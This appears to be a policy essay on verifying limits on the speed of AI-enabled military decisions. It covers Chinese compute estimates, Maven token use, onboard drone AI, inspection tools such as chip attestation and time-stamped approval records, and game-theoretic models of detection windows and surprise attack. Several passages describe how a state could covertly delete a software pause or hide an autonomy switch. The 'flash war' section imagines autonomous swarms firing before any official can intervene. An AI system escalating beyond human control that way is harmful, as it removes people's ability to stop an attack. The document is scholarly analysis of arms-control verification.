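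In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units and worked out how much heat they could remove, which gave the power available for computers. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. To tell which of the other buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured smears in the images, a sign of turning fans.

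They then estimated the number of chips in the buildings from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger could have from about 3% to 12% of its capacity. The estimate is partly uncertain because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding district. If every rack were in use, the estimate would rise by almost a third. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

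An H100-equivalent measures peak operations per second, not response time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the method divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, and cautions that operations per second alone are an incomplete measure. Two chips can have the same score but very different memory bandwidth. If operations were the only limit, Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many copies of a model as Horinger, but a single copy on Colossus 2 might run at almost any speed relative to one on Horinger.

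China's own totals are harder to use. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives Inner Mongolia's computing capacity as 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, but converting the total into a number of chips requires knowing how many bits each operation uses. If the total refers to 8-bit operations, it equals about 184,000 H100s, and Horinger accounts for 44% of it. If it refers to 16-bit operations, which H100s do half as fast, it equals about 368,000 H100s, and Horinger's share is 22%. Two governments could therefore report the same number of petaflops while one had twice as much hardware as the other.

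Production is a better starting point for estimating national capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor) as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in computing output of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. These figures leave out the Nvidia chips that China has imported, so they overstate the gap between the United States and China.

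The gap is probably still very large. It limits how many AI systems China can build and how quickly its companies can develop new models. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a missile-defence crew could get one good answer from one system. China's armed forces could reserve a few of Huawei's 384-chip systems for that crew, and the shortage elsewhere in the country wouldn't slow the crew's answers.

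### Twenty billion tokens a day

The Pentagon has released one figure for how much computing its forces use in a war. Breaking Defense reported that use of Maven's AI tools peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a single day during the Iran campaign. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level, which implies an earlier peak of around 440 million tokens.

Twenty billion tokens a day is about 231,000 a second. In the earlier example, one set of seven chips could produce up to 16,000 tokens a second, so about 15 sets, or roughly 100 chips, could have handled the load. If all the use fell within eight hours, the load would have required about 300 chips. Maven's models may be larger and its hardware less efficient, so the real number could easily be several times higher. But many of the tokens were probably documents that the models read rather than text they wrote, and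 reading takes much less time because models can read many tokens at once.

Whatever the exact number, it is tiny compared with Colossus 2, which has the capacity of more than a million H100s. A rival could count the chips in every large data centre in the United States to within 1% and still be off by thousands, many more than this estimate for Maven's busiest day.

The total also doesn't show how long anyone waited. Twenty billion tokens could be 20 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 2,000 investigations of ten million tokens each. In the example, an answer takes 2.5 seconds. An investigation would take almost seven hours in one stream, or about ten minutes if the work could be split among 40 streams. The Pentagon also reported that Maven's classified usage grew by 89% in a month, far less than the growth in tokens. The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest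 that people were giving the system longer jobs, which could have made the typical wait longer.

The number of tokens per target isn't a useful measure either. US forces hit an average of 342 targets a day, so peak token use works out at about 58 million tokens per target. But staff also used Maven to summarise reports and build their own software, and the Pentagon hasn't said how much of the total was related to strikes.

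### Better software on the same chips

A chip count would go out of date even if nobody bought another chip. If engineers could store each of the example model's parameters in four bits instead of eight without losing too much accuracy, the chips would read only 50 GB per token, and the limit for one stream would double to 800 tokens a second. The chips would serve an officer twice as fast, but their TPP score wouldn't change, because a chip that does twice as many operations at half the bit length gets the same score.

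Engineers can also train a smaller model to imitate a large one. A model with 10 billion parameters needs a tenth as much reading and arithmetic, so in the example one stream could run at 4,000 tokens a second and all streams together at 160,000. The smaller model will usually be worse at unfamiliar problems, but it may be good enough for a narrow job such as matching weapons to targets.

Another method avoids the limit of one token at a time. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its parameters. If each reading yields three tokens on average, the stream can run up to three times as fast, though the time the small model takes reduces the gain. The text is as good as before because the large model rejects any token it would not have produced itself.

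Nvidia recently increased throughput 2.7-fold in six months through software alone. To hold throughput steady after a gain that large, a treaty would have to cut the permitted number of chips by 63%. Few governments would agree to cuts of that size every six months. One result for one model is weak evidence of a long-term rate, and the gain may not apply to military software. But BIS had already accepted in 2006 that better software could sometimes double a computer's performance on a given application, and that no simple measure could account for this.

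More efficient software doesn't always produce faster answers, because developers can use the gain to improve quality instead. If a system generates tokens 2.7 times as fast but uses four times as many to reason, each answer takes about 1.5 times as long. To estimate response time, an observer who knew everything about the chips and the software's efficiency would still need to know the model's reasoning limit, which a commander could change during a battle.

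### AI on board weapons

Many military tasks don't need a data centre. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle and steer towards it can run a small image-recognition model on an onboard chip. If its camera takes 30 pictures a second, the model has to process each one within 33 milliseconds to keep up. If each picture takes 20 billion operations, the chip needs to do 600 billion a second. Small circuit boards for robots can already do tens of trillions a second.

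A small chip on board a drone can respond to camera pictures sooner than a large data centre can. A drone flying at 30 metres a second and taking 30 pictures a second travels one metre between pictures. If it had to send each picture to a distant data centre and wait half a second for the answer, it would travel 15 metres before the answer arrived. An enemy could also jam the radio link, which is a major reason to put the AI on board.

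These chips add very little to any of the official measures. A board that does 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 400, a twelfth of the 4,800 that triggers US export controls. Ten thousand drones with one board each would have a combined TPP of 4 million, a third of the new threshold for remote access. That equals about 250 H100s, or 0.3% of Horinger. If a treaty compared two countries by their data-centre capacity, the result would hardly change when one of them built the 10,000 drones and the other built none.

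Counting the small chips separately would be very difficult because companies put similar ones in cars, cameras and factory robots. A state could also store the chips apart from the drones and fit them later. Counting the drones would be easier, but the count wouldn't show which ones find their own targets and which need a pilot.

Large data centres can still help a country build better drones, for example by simulating millions of flights or training a large model for a smaller one to imitate, so limiting them might slow the development of onboard AI. But engineers can train a simple image-recognition model on a handful of chips, far below the thousands that Baker and colleagues have in mind. Once the model is on board, shutting down the state's data centres would not slow the drone's reactions.

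## Verifying speed and detecting a breach in time

The number of chips a force has is a poor guide to how quickly it responds, so parties to a speed limit would have to check the response time itself. If they agreed that targeting software must pause for 30 seconds before it releases a weapon, an inspector could time the pause. But the inspector would not learn how fast the system could respond without it. The pause may be a single number in a settings file, which an engineer could change to zero without leaving a mark on the building or the weapon.

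Gubrud and Altmann (2013) faced the same problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* when they asked how states could verify a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Some weapons already find, track and rank targets and wait only for a person's "go" signal. A software switch could be enough to make such a weapon fully autonomous, and Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that no such switch exists.

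Reading a weapon's code wouldn't show conclusively whether it is autonomous. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, points out that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, and that a state could disguise or encrypt it. Inspecting the hardware doesn't help much either. An armed vehicle with no cockpit and no radio link to an operator is presumably autonomous, but one that has both may also be able to operate autonomously.

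Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write that inspectors told the two apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI yet.

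Tests and rehearsals are harder to hide than changes to code. Gubrud and Altmann expect that a state would have to test powerful autonomous weapons extensively in autonomous mode and would struggle to conceal tests on that scale. A force that plans to drop human approval across a whole air campaign may also struggle to hide its preparations, since its crews would need to rehearse. But deleting a 30-second pause would not change how crews fly or load aircraft, so a state could probably do it without a rehearsal.

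### When proof of compliance exposes a weakness

Inspectors who lived in the headquarters, watched every screen and copied every log could still catch a lot of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom allow this. They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to be sure it hasn't. The rival needs a minimum level of access to have a good enough chance of detecting cheating. But there is also a maximum, because if the access reveals too much, the rival may do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, the two states can't make a deal, even though one would save them both money.

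Britain faced this problem between the world wars, when it opposed inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how few weapons it had in stock. The head of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", partly because France was relying on a British promise to defend it. Limits on large warships were much easier to agree on. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal a violation while other navies still had time to respond. The naval treaties therefore didn't need inspections.

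In the INF talks, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides eventually settled on narrower inspections. The American plan included a sensor outside a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a state can deploy a weapon quickly and at many sites, and when the weapon resembles civilian technology. Military software has all three features. Decision times add another problem, because disclosing the number that proves compliance may expose a weakness. Suppose an air-defence crew and its software take 40 seconds from detecting a missile to firing at it. In that time, a weapon at five times the speed of sound covers about 68 km, and a cruise missile at the speed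 of an airliner covers about 10 km. A rival who knows the response time can work out how close each missile must get before radar detects it in order to hit before the crew can fire.

A device like the factory sensor could hide the exact figure and report only whether the crew waits at least 30 seconds. But an attacker would still learn that it has at least 30 seconds. The problem is smaller for planned attacks. If a state always takes at least ten minutes to approve the bombing of a bridge, the bridge's owner gains little from knowing it. A treaty could therefore leave out defences against incoming missiles and shells, as Gubrud and Altmann suggest for cases where people are too slow to respond. But it would then not limit some of the fastest military systems.

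Coe and Vaynman draw their historical evidence from the interwar period, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes. These cases account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. That percentage shows how important the cases were, not how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. Still, the documents they cite show that officials worried about this trade-off, so it was more than an excuse.

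### Daley's three warnings

Daley (2026) applies this history to AI in *Proving the Negative*. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size in advance and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories and data-centre owners would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise. Daley assumes that both want this, but a country that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would not.

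He first warns that collecting evidence of compliance also exposes secrets. Missile silos are visible to satellites and have no civilian use, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere in between, because they are large and visible but the same chips may serve both a chatbot and an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers and which sites work for the military.

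Daley also warns that better analysis can make monitoring more dangerous to the state that accepts it. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the schedule of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the data and study it again with better AI. Information about decision times could leak quickly. Suppose a crew's response time is between 0 and 64 seconds, and inspectors may ask only whether it is longer than a given number. Each answer can halve the range, so six answers are enough to find the time to within a second. A treaty would therefore have to fix which question inspectors may ask, as well as the form of the answer.

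The third warning is that governments decide politically how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an agreement can always point to some form of cheating that inspectors might miss. They could easily make this objection to a speed limit, because nobody can rule out a hidden switch.

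Daley fears that these problems will make one another worse. A state afraid of spying restricts access. Its rival then has more doubt, so the rival's politicians demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that inspectors should receive only the answer about compliance, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He also wants experts from both sides to test the methods together before governments commit to positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

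Daley acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that filterability works against a determined state. The loop he describes is a prediction, since no AI agreement has gone through it. He also gives politics more weight than Coe and Vaynman do. They think domestic opposition is hard to overcome only because the security risk is usually real. If they are right, many opponents would change their minds given a good filter, but on Daley's view some of them would find another objection.

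NIPP (2026), a US security policy institute, rejects the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against a limit on AI as a whole but weaker against a rule about one specific act, such as firing a weapon without human approval, because the parties could apply that rule without counting or capping AI.

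### Tools that computer inspectors could use

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify rules on large-scale computing: security features in chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors could use these to check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that there was no undeclared computing. None was meant to measure response time, so some would be much more useful than others for verifying a speed limit.

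Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips and measure its power use. Power use gives a rough estimate of how much computing the chips did, and so of the most text or analysis they could have produced. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared work an owner could hide from an inspector who only measures power and checks the declared number format. Inspectors can reduce that amount by rerunning the declared work on their own hardware. But software that waits 30 seconds after making a recommendation does the same computing as software that acts at once, so a power meter would barely detect that the pause had been removed. The meter might, however, reveal that a headquarters had become unusually busy, which its government may want to hide before an attack. Counting chips is simple, but inspectors would still need sensors and sealed server cases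 that both sides trusted, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved engineering problems.

A tap on the data centre's connections would be better for timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records everything entering and leaving a group of AI chips, so that inspectors can check it later. If the device also stamped the time on each message, inspectors could see, for example, that a request went in at 12:00:00 and the answer came out at 12:00:04. This would measure the software's latency directly, but only in the mode the state was using. It would miss any human approval given elsewhere and any drones that carry their own chips. The messages could include target lists, so the state would have to be sure that nobody could read them without permission. The gateway is still a schematic design.

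Inspectors could also pick an old computation and repeat it. AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small differences in their order can change the result slightly. A cheating state could blame such differences for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses how to make the repeated result match bit for bit, and cites a claim by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its own software for consistent results loses very little speed. An exact match would prove which model produced a recommendation, but not how long the original run took or whether an officer saw the recommendation before a weapon fired.

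Chips that attest to their own use come closest to solving the problem of a deleted pause. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement that identifies it. In principle, a targeting computer could use this to prove to inspectors, months after they had left, that it was still running the approved version with the 30-second pause. Nvidia's H100 already has such a protected area. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the method as needing more research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. It also cites an assessment that detailed checks of a chip's work aren't yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data, which a military would be very reluctant to show.

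Such a statement is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because users must now trust the chip's maker and whoever checks the signatures. China would have to trust Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust Huawei. Even a true statement covers only the chip that produced it, so a state could keep an unrestricted copy of the software on another computer.

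People may be the best source on unrestricted speed. Programmers would know if the software had a hidden fast mode, as would any officers who had trained with it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying don't depend on new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available methods. But a small, loyal group may keep a secret, and a setting that removes a pause requires very few people.

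### Time-stamped proof of human approval

Because Gubrud and Altmann thought inspectors couldn't prove the absence of a hidden switch, they proposed checking each attack instead. A state would have to be able to show that a person had approved it. Their system works as follows:

1. An operator chooses a target and gives the command to attack. The console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
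2. A recorder called a "glass box", whose design is public, turns this file into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the file would produce a different hash. The recorder stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second recorder on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes and times on periodic visits. The state keeps the full files.

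If a rival later questions an attack, the state produces the file. Inspectors calculate its hash again and check that it matches the one they hold. They also compare the time of the command with the time the weapon fired. If the weapon fired at 12:00:05 and the command came at 12:00:09, the command can't have caused the shot.

The system would show exactly how long a weapon took to fire after the command. The file would also need to record when the target first appeared on the screen to show how long the operator considered it. If the target appeared at 12:00:00 and the operator approved the attack at 12:00:02, inspectors would know the operator had two seconds to decide. This would help them identify approvals that were only a formality, and states would need a similar record to enforce a minimum decision time. But the record would cover only attacks that took place, not how fast the force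 could act without its operators.

A thief who stole the inspectors' database would learn when and how often a state's weapons fired, because the database stores times with the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann's argument that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish" is true only of the hashes. Inspectors could reduce the risk by collecting the hashes and times long after the events, but they would then discover violations later.

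The cryptography is simple and well understood. The rest of the scheme was a "conceptual sketch" in 2013, and parts of it look difficult. The state would have to register every remotely operated weapon, and any weapon it left out would have no recorder. Gubrud and Altmann also accept that it is hard to prove which person gave a command.

Checking every file would expose a great deal, so Gubrud's later article suggests opening files only after suspicious events, perhaps with a quota of random checks. Random checks can work fairly well. If a state carries out 1,000 attacks, ten of them without approval, and inspectors open 100 files at random, they have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the ten. However, they could do this only after the targets had been hit.

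### How soon is soon enough?

If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the state has finished it and copied the model, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time a state would have. Gan's model covers AI development rather than the speed of military decisions, but it is the clearest account so far of why this time can shrink during an agreement.

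Two countries agree to stop making their most advanced AI more capable. One is ahead, and the other is six months behind. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. So

*D* + *L* < *T*

where *D* is the delay before detection, *L* is the time the leader needs to respond and *T* is the follower's catch-up time. The response window is *T* − *L*, the time a state has to act on a breach before the breach gives a lasting advantage.

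At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the six-month lead. It is longer than the lead because the follower initially makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and it has less to absorb as it gets closer. Most of its later progress has to come from its own, slower research.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In Gan's example, total computing capacity doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The later the follower breaks the agreement, the faster it catches up. It needs 8.61 months if it cheats after one year and 5.74 months if it cheats after two. The leader's lead stays the same during the pause, so an observer who measured only the gap would miss this change. Detecting a breach after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but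 if the follower cheats at month 12, it will have caught up more than a month before the leader finds out.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time gets 1.0 because the race resumes. Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month, so the chance of catching a cheat within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

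3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This gives *mw* ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.032, which gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if caught. It is less reassuring for the leader, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating rather than racing, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. At that maximum, the shortest window that still deters cheating, which Gan calls the critical window, is 0.383/*m*, or 6.89 months before rounding.

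| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to find a breach, with just enough monitoring to deter it (months) | Cost of that monitoring to each country | Worth paying (at most 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 1.80 | no |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer choose to cooperate. By month 24 they could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave each country with a payoff of 0.699, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

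The estimate that cooperation ends at month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Computing capacity that doubles every three months instead of six has the same effect. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and an agreement that also commits both countries to the same safety research lasts until month 25.5. If the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader, it catches up 4.4 months from the start, and the countries never agree at the basic monitoring cost.

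Gan says the payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrations, not estimates. Gan also assumes that findings are always true, so nobody restarts a race over a false alarm, and that being overtaken is a serious loss even if temporary. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. A leader that cared only about reaching that level first could tolerate the breach.

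For a military agreement, the biggest omission in Gan's model is the security risk of transparency. Gan mentions Coe and Vaynman's argument but counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Doubling the monitoring cost in the model rules out cooperation from the first day. The effect would be similar if governments feared the spying as much as they disliked the expense.

### Breaches that last seconds

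The same inequality applies to a limit on the speed of military operations, but *T* can be extremely short. A state that deletes its 30-second pause just before an attack gets the benefit in the first exchange of fire. Its rival would have to detect the change and respond within seconds or minutes, before an inspector could reach the building.

Gan's formula implies that shortening the window from 12 months to ten minutes, with the same payoffs, would require roughly 50,000 times as much monitoring, enough to discover a breach after 26 minutes on average. The payoffs in a war would be quite different, so only the scale of the number matters. Inspections can't work at that pace, but an automatic monitor might if it sent an alert the moment anyone changed the software. The rival's officials would then have a few minutes to decide whether the alert meant an attack or an innocent update of the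 kind that worries Lamberth and Scharre. They could save those minutes by letting their own software drop its pause whenever an alert arrived, but then a single false alarm could remove the pause on both sides.

Records of human approval could still discourage cheating by making punishment possible later. Gubrud thinks the risk of exposure would be a sufficient deterrent. That is plausible for a single drone strike, or in a long war where a state needs its allies, but much less convincing for a surprise attack that leaders expect to decide the war. The rival would also most likely punish a violation by ignoring the limit too. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other.

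A better approach may be to make the breach slower. One option Lamberth and Scharre raise is to fix the pause in hardware. A state would then have to replace a part in each weapon instead of changing a setting. If that took three weeks for a whole missile force, inspectors who visited every week would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The state could prepare by storing the new parts nearby, so inspectors would have to look for those as well. The method would do little to slow a breach involving software in a headquarters, where staff could move the work to another computer.

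States can also limit how much they would lose from a breach. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring were perfect and revealed no secrets, a state would be no worse off after a breach than if it had never signed, even if it responded slowly. Under a speed limit, the state that complies would be somewhat worse off, because its own pause is still in place when the attack comes. But it loses no more than the length of that pause, provided it has otherwise prepared to face a rival without one. A 30-second pause would use up a tenth of the time if the state has five minutes to respond, and three-quarters if it has 40 seconds.

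## How a speed gap changes perceived advantage and stability

A government that expects only 40 seconds of warning may decide to strike first. Its decision will depend partly on the speed gap and partly on how much its leaders think the gap would harm them in a war, though they may know very little about the gap or its effects.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational enemies could drive each other into a war neither wanted. The later version, in Schelling (1980), opens with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

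A government in this position can compare the value of striking with the value of waiting. Let *P* be the value of peace, *F* the value of striking first and *S* the value of being struck. If the government thinks the chance of an attack is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*P* + *qS* on average. Assume that striking is worth *F* whatever the rival was planning. The government then does better to strike if

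*q* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*)

With *P* = 0, *F* = −2 and *S* = −4, the threshold is 2/4, or 50%. Now suppose the government decides its rival's AI is so fast that *S*, the payoff from being struck, is −10 instead. The threshold falls to 2/10, or 20%, so a much weaker suspicion is enough to make it attack.

Schelling's own condition is slightly more general. It compares the loss from attacking a rival who would not have attacked with the loss from waiting for a rival who does. In the first example, each mistake leads to a loss of 2, so the government strikes if an attack is more likely than not. In the second, waiting by mistake leads to a loss of 8, so a one-in-five chance of an attack is enough.

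*S* is a government's belief about a war that hasn't happened, and *q* is its belief about its rival's intentions, so none of these values is a measured speed. A government that doesn't know it is ten minutes slower than its rival keeps the 50% threshold, while one that is just as fast as its rival may lower its threshold to 20% after reading alarming reports about the rival's AI.

A speed gap can also change *F*, and then the result may be quite different:

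| What the government believes | *F* | *S* | Strikes if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are equally fast | −2 | −4 | 50% |
| It is slower and would lose far more if struck | −2 | −10 | 20% |
| It is slower, and its own first strike would mostly fail too | −8 | −10 | 80% |
| It is faster, and its first strike would go well | −1 | −4 | 25% |

A state fast enough to overwhelm a slower rival may also be able to defeat that rival's first strike. This leaves the slower state little reason to try one, while the faster state may become more tempted to attack. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a speed gap alone doesn't determine which side is more dangerous.

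Schelling found that each side's fear doesn't add to the other's if both calculate correctly and both know the basic risk that the other will attack through accident or madness. If that risk is below both sides' thresholds for attacking, they have nothing to fear beyond that risk, but if it is above even one threshold, both attack.

Suppose that in a severe crisis each side sees a basic risk of 30% that the other will attack, and each would strike only if that risk exceeded 50%, so both wait. If one side then starts to believe that it is dangerously slow, its threshold falls to 20% and it prefers to strike. Its rival can work this out, so it is certain it will be attacked and strikes too, even though its own threshold is still 50%.

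Even states that act on calculation can gradually make each other more afraid through their warning systems. Officers who require less evidence before raising an alarm miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. A frightened state will usually accept more false alarms. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival becomes more frightened and accepts more false alarms too.

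The size of the effect depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that whenever one state's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, the other's rises by half a point in response. If an untested AI system then adds one point to the first state's risk, that state's risk rises by a total of 1.33 points after these reactions, and its rival's by 0.67. If each reacts by 0.9 points, the increases are 5.3 and 4.7. If each reacts by a full point, the model has no stable level. Faster weapons would probably strengthen these reactions, because officers would have less time to collect evidence.

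Both states would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling thought such a deal would be difficult because neither state can observe how long the other's officers will wait to be sure an attack is real. Similarly, neither can observe whether the other's targeting software keeps to a promised 30-second pause.

### Flash wars

Altmann and Sauer (2017) fear that machines could start a war while reacting to each other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* describes a crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms of autonomous drones close together. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether the other is attacking, and if it waits it may lose the swarm. It might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a malfunctioning drone's swerve for an attack. If one swarm fires, the other fires back, and the fighting begins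 before any official can stop it.

The two militaries couldn't test for this beforehand, because neither would let its software train against the other's. Civilian programs have already interacted in ways their owners didn't expect. In 2011 two Amazon sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. In May 2010 high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange, which ended after automatic circuit breakers suspended trading.

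Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). A stock exchange can halt trading, but no authority has similar power over two armies. In October 2025 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that militaries could be drawn into an arms race in speed, each removing people from decisions because it fears the other will. He likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how anyone would apply one.

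The comparison with stock markets is imperfect because trading programs only exchange messages, whereas ships and aircraft have to travel, which usually gives officials some time to intervene. Two swarms in contact might start shooting within a second, but armies elsewhere would take hours or days to join in. A flash war seems most plausible between forces already in range of each other or in cyberspace, where Scharre also expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI.

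Even a brief exchange could be disastrous if it involved nuclear warning systems. During the Cold War, Soviet and American systems mistook sunlight on clouds and a training tape for attacks. People had time to check, because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. Altmann and Sauer worry that militaries will give up such checks to gain speed.

Their argument, though, is about two fast sides rather than a gap between them. They accept that this kind of escalation wouldn't occur if only one side had autonomous weapons, since the slower side's human operators would break the chain of reactions. If the slower side removes those operators to match its rival's speed, it closes the gap but creates the danger of a flash war. A treaty that helped the slower side catch up could therefore increase this risk, while one that slowed both sides equally would reduce it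 without changing the gap.

A gap can still be dangerous in other ways. Altmann and Sauer expect cheap swarms to make deliberate attacks more tempting, because they are hard to defend against and put no pilots at risk. A state that fears such an attack on its headquarters or missiles might adopt launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear weapons before the incoming ones land. It might also authorize local commanders in advance to fire if the capital is destroyed. Either policy helps a slow state retaliate, but leaves less opportunity to discover that the warning was false.

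### Horowitz's reply

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, sets out these dangers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and argues that many of them would arise only if governments acted against their own interests. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to start a nuclear war, so both have reason not to give an unreliable machine the power to launch missiles.

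Horowitz's main argument is about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state whose submarines could retaliate the next day doesn't need software that retaliates within seconds. The more confident it is in those submarines, the less reason it has to accept an AI system that is fast but might fail. Such confidence also helps explain why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system. A less confident state may be more willing to take the risk. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples, and thinks Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones fits the same pattern.

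The first-strike formula supports part of this. If both sides are sure to retaliate, striking first is nearly as bad as being struck. For example, if *F* = −9 and *S* = −10, a government would attack only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 90%. A lead of a few seconds in software would hardly change that.

AI could weaken this confidence by finding the missiles and submarines that are supposed to survive an attack. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher at once, send the locations to its weapons and wait for them to arrive. If a weapon takes ten minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be almost 7 km away. Weapons that receive new directions in flight would reduce this problem, but the attacker would still have to solve it for nearly every launcher in the country, and for submarines too.

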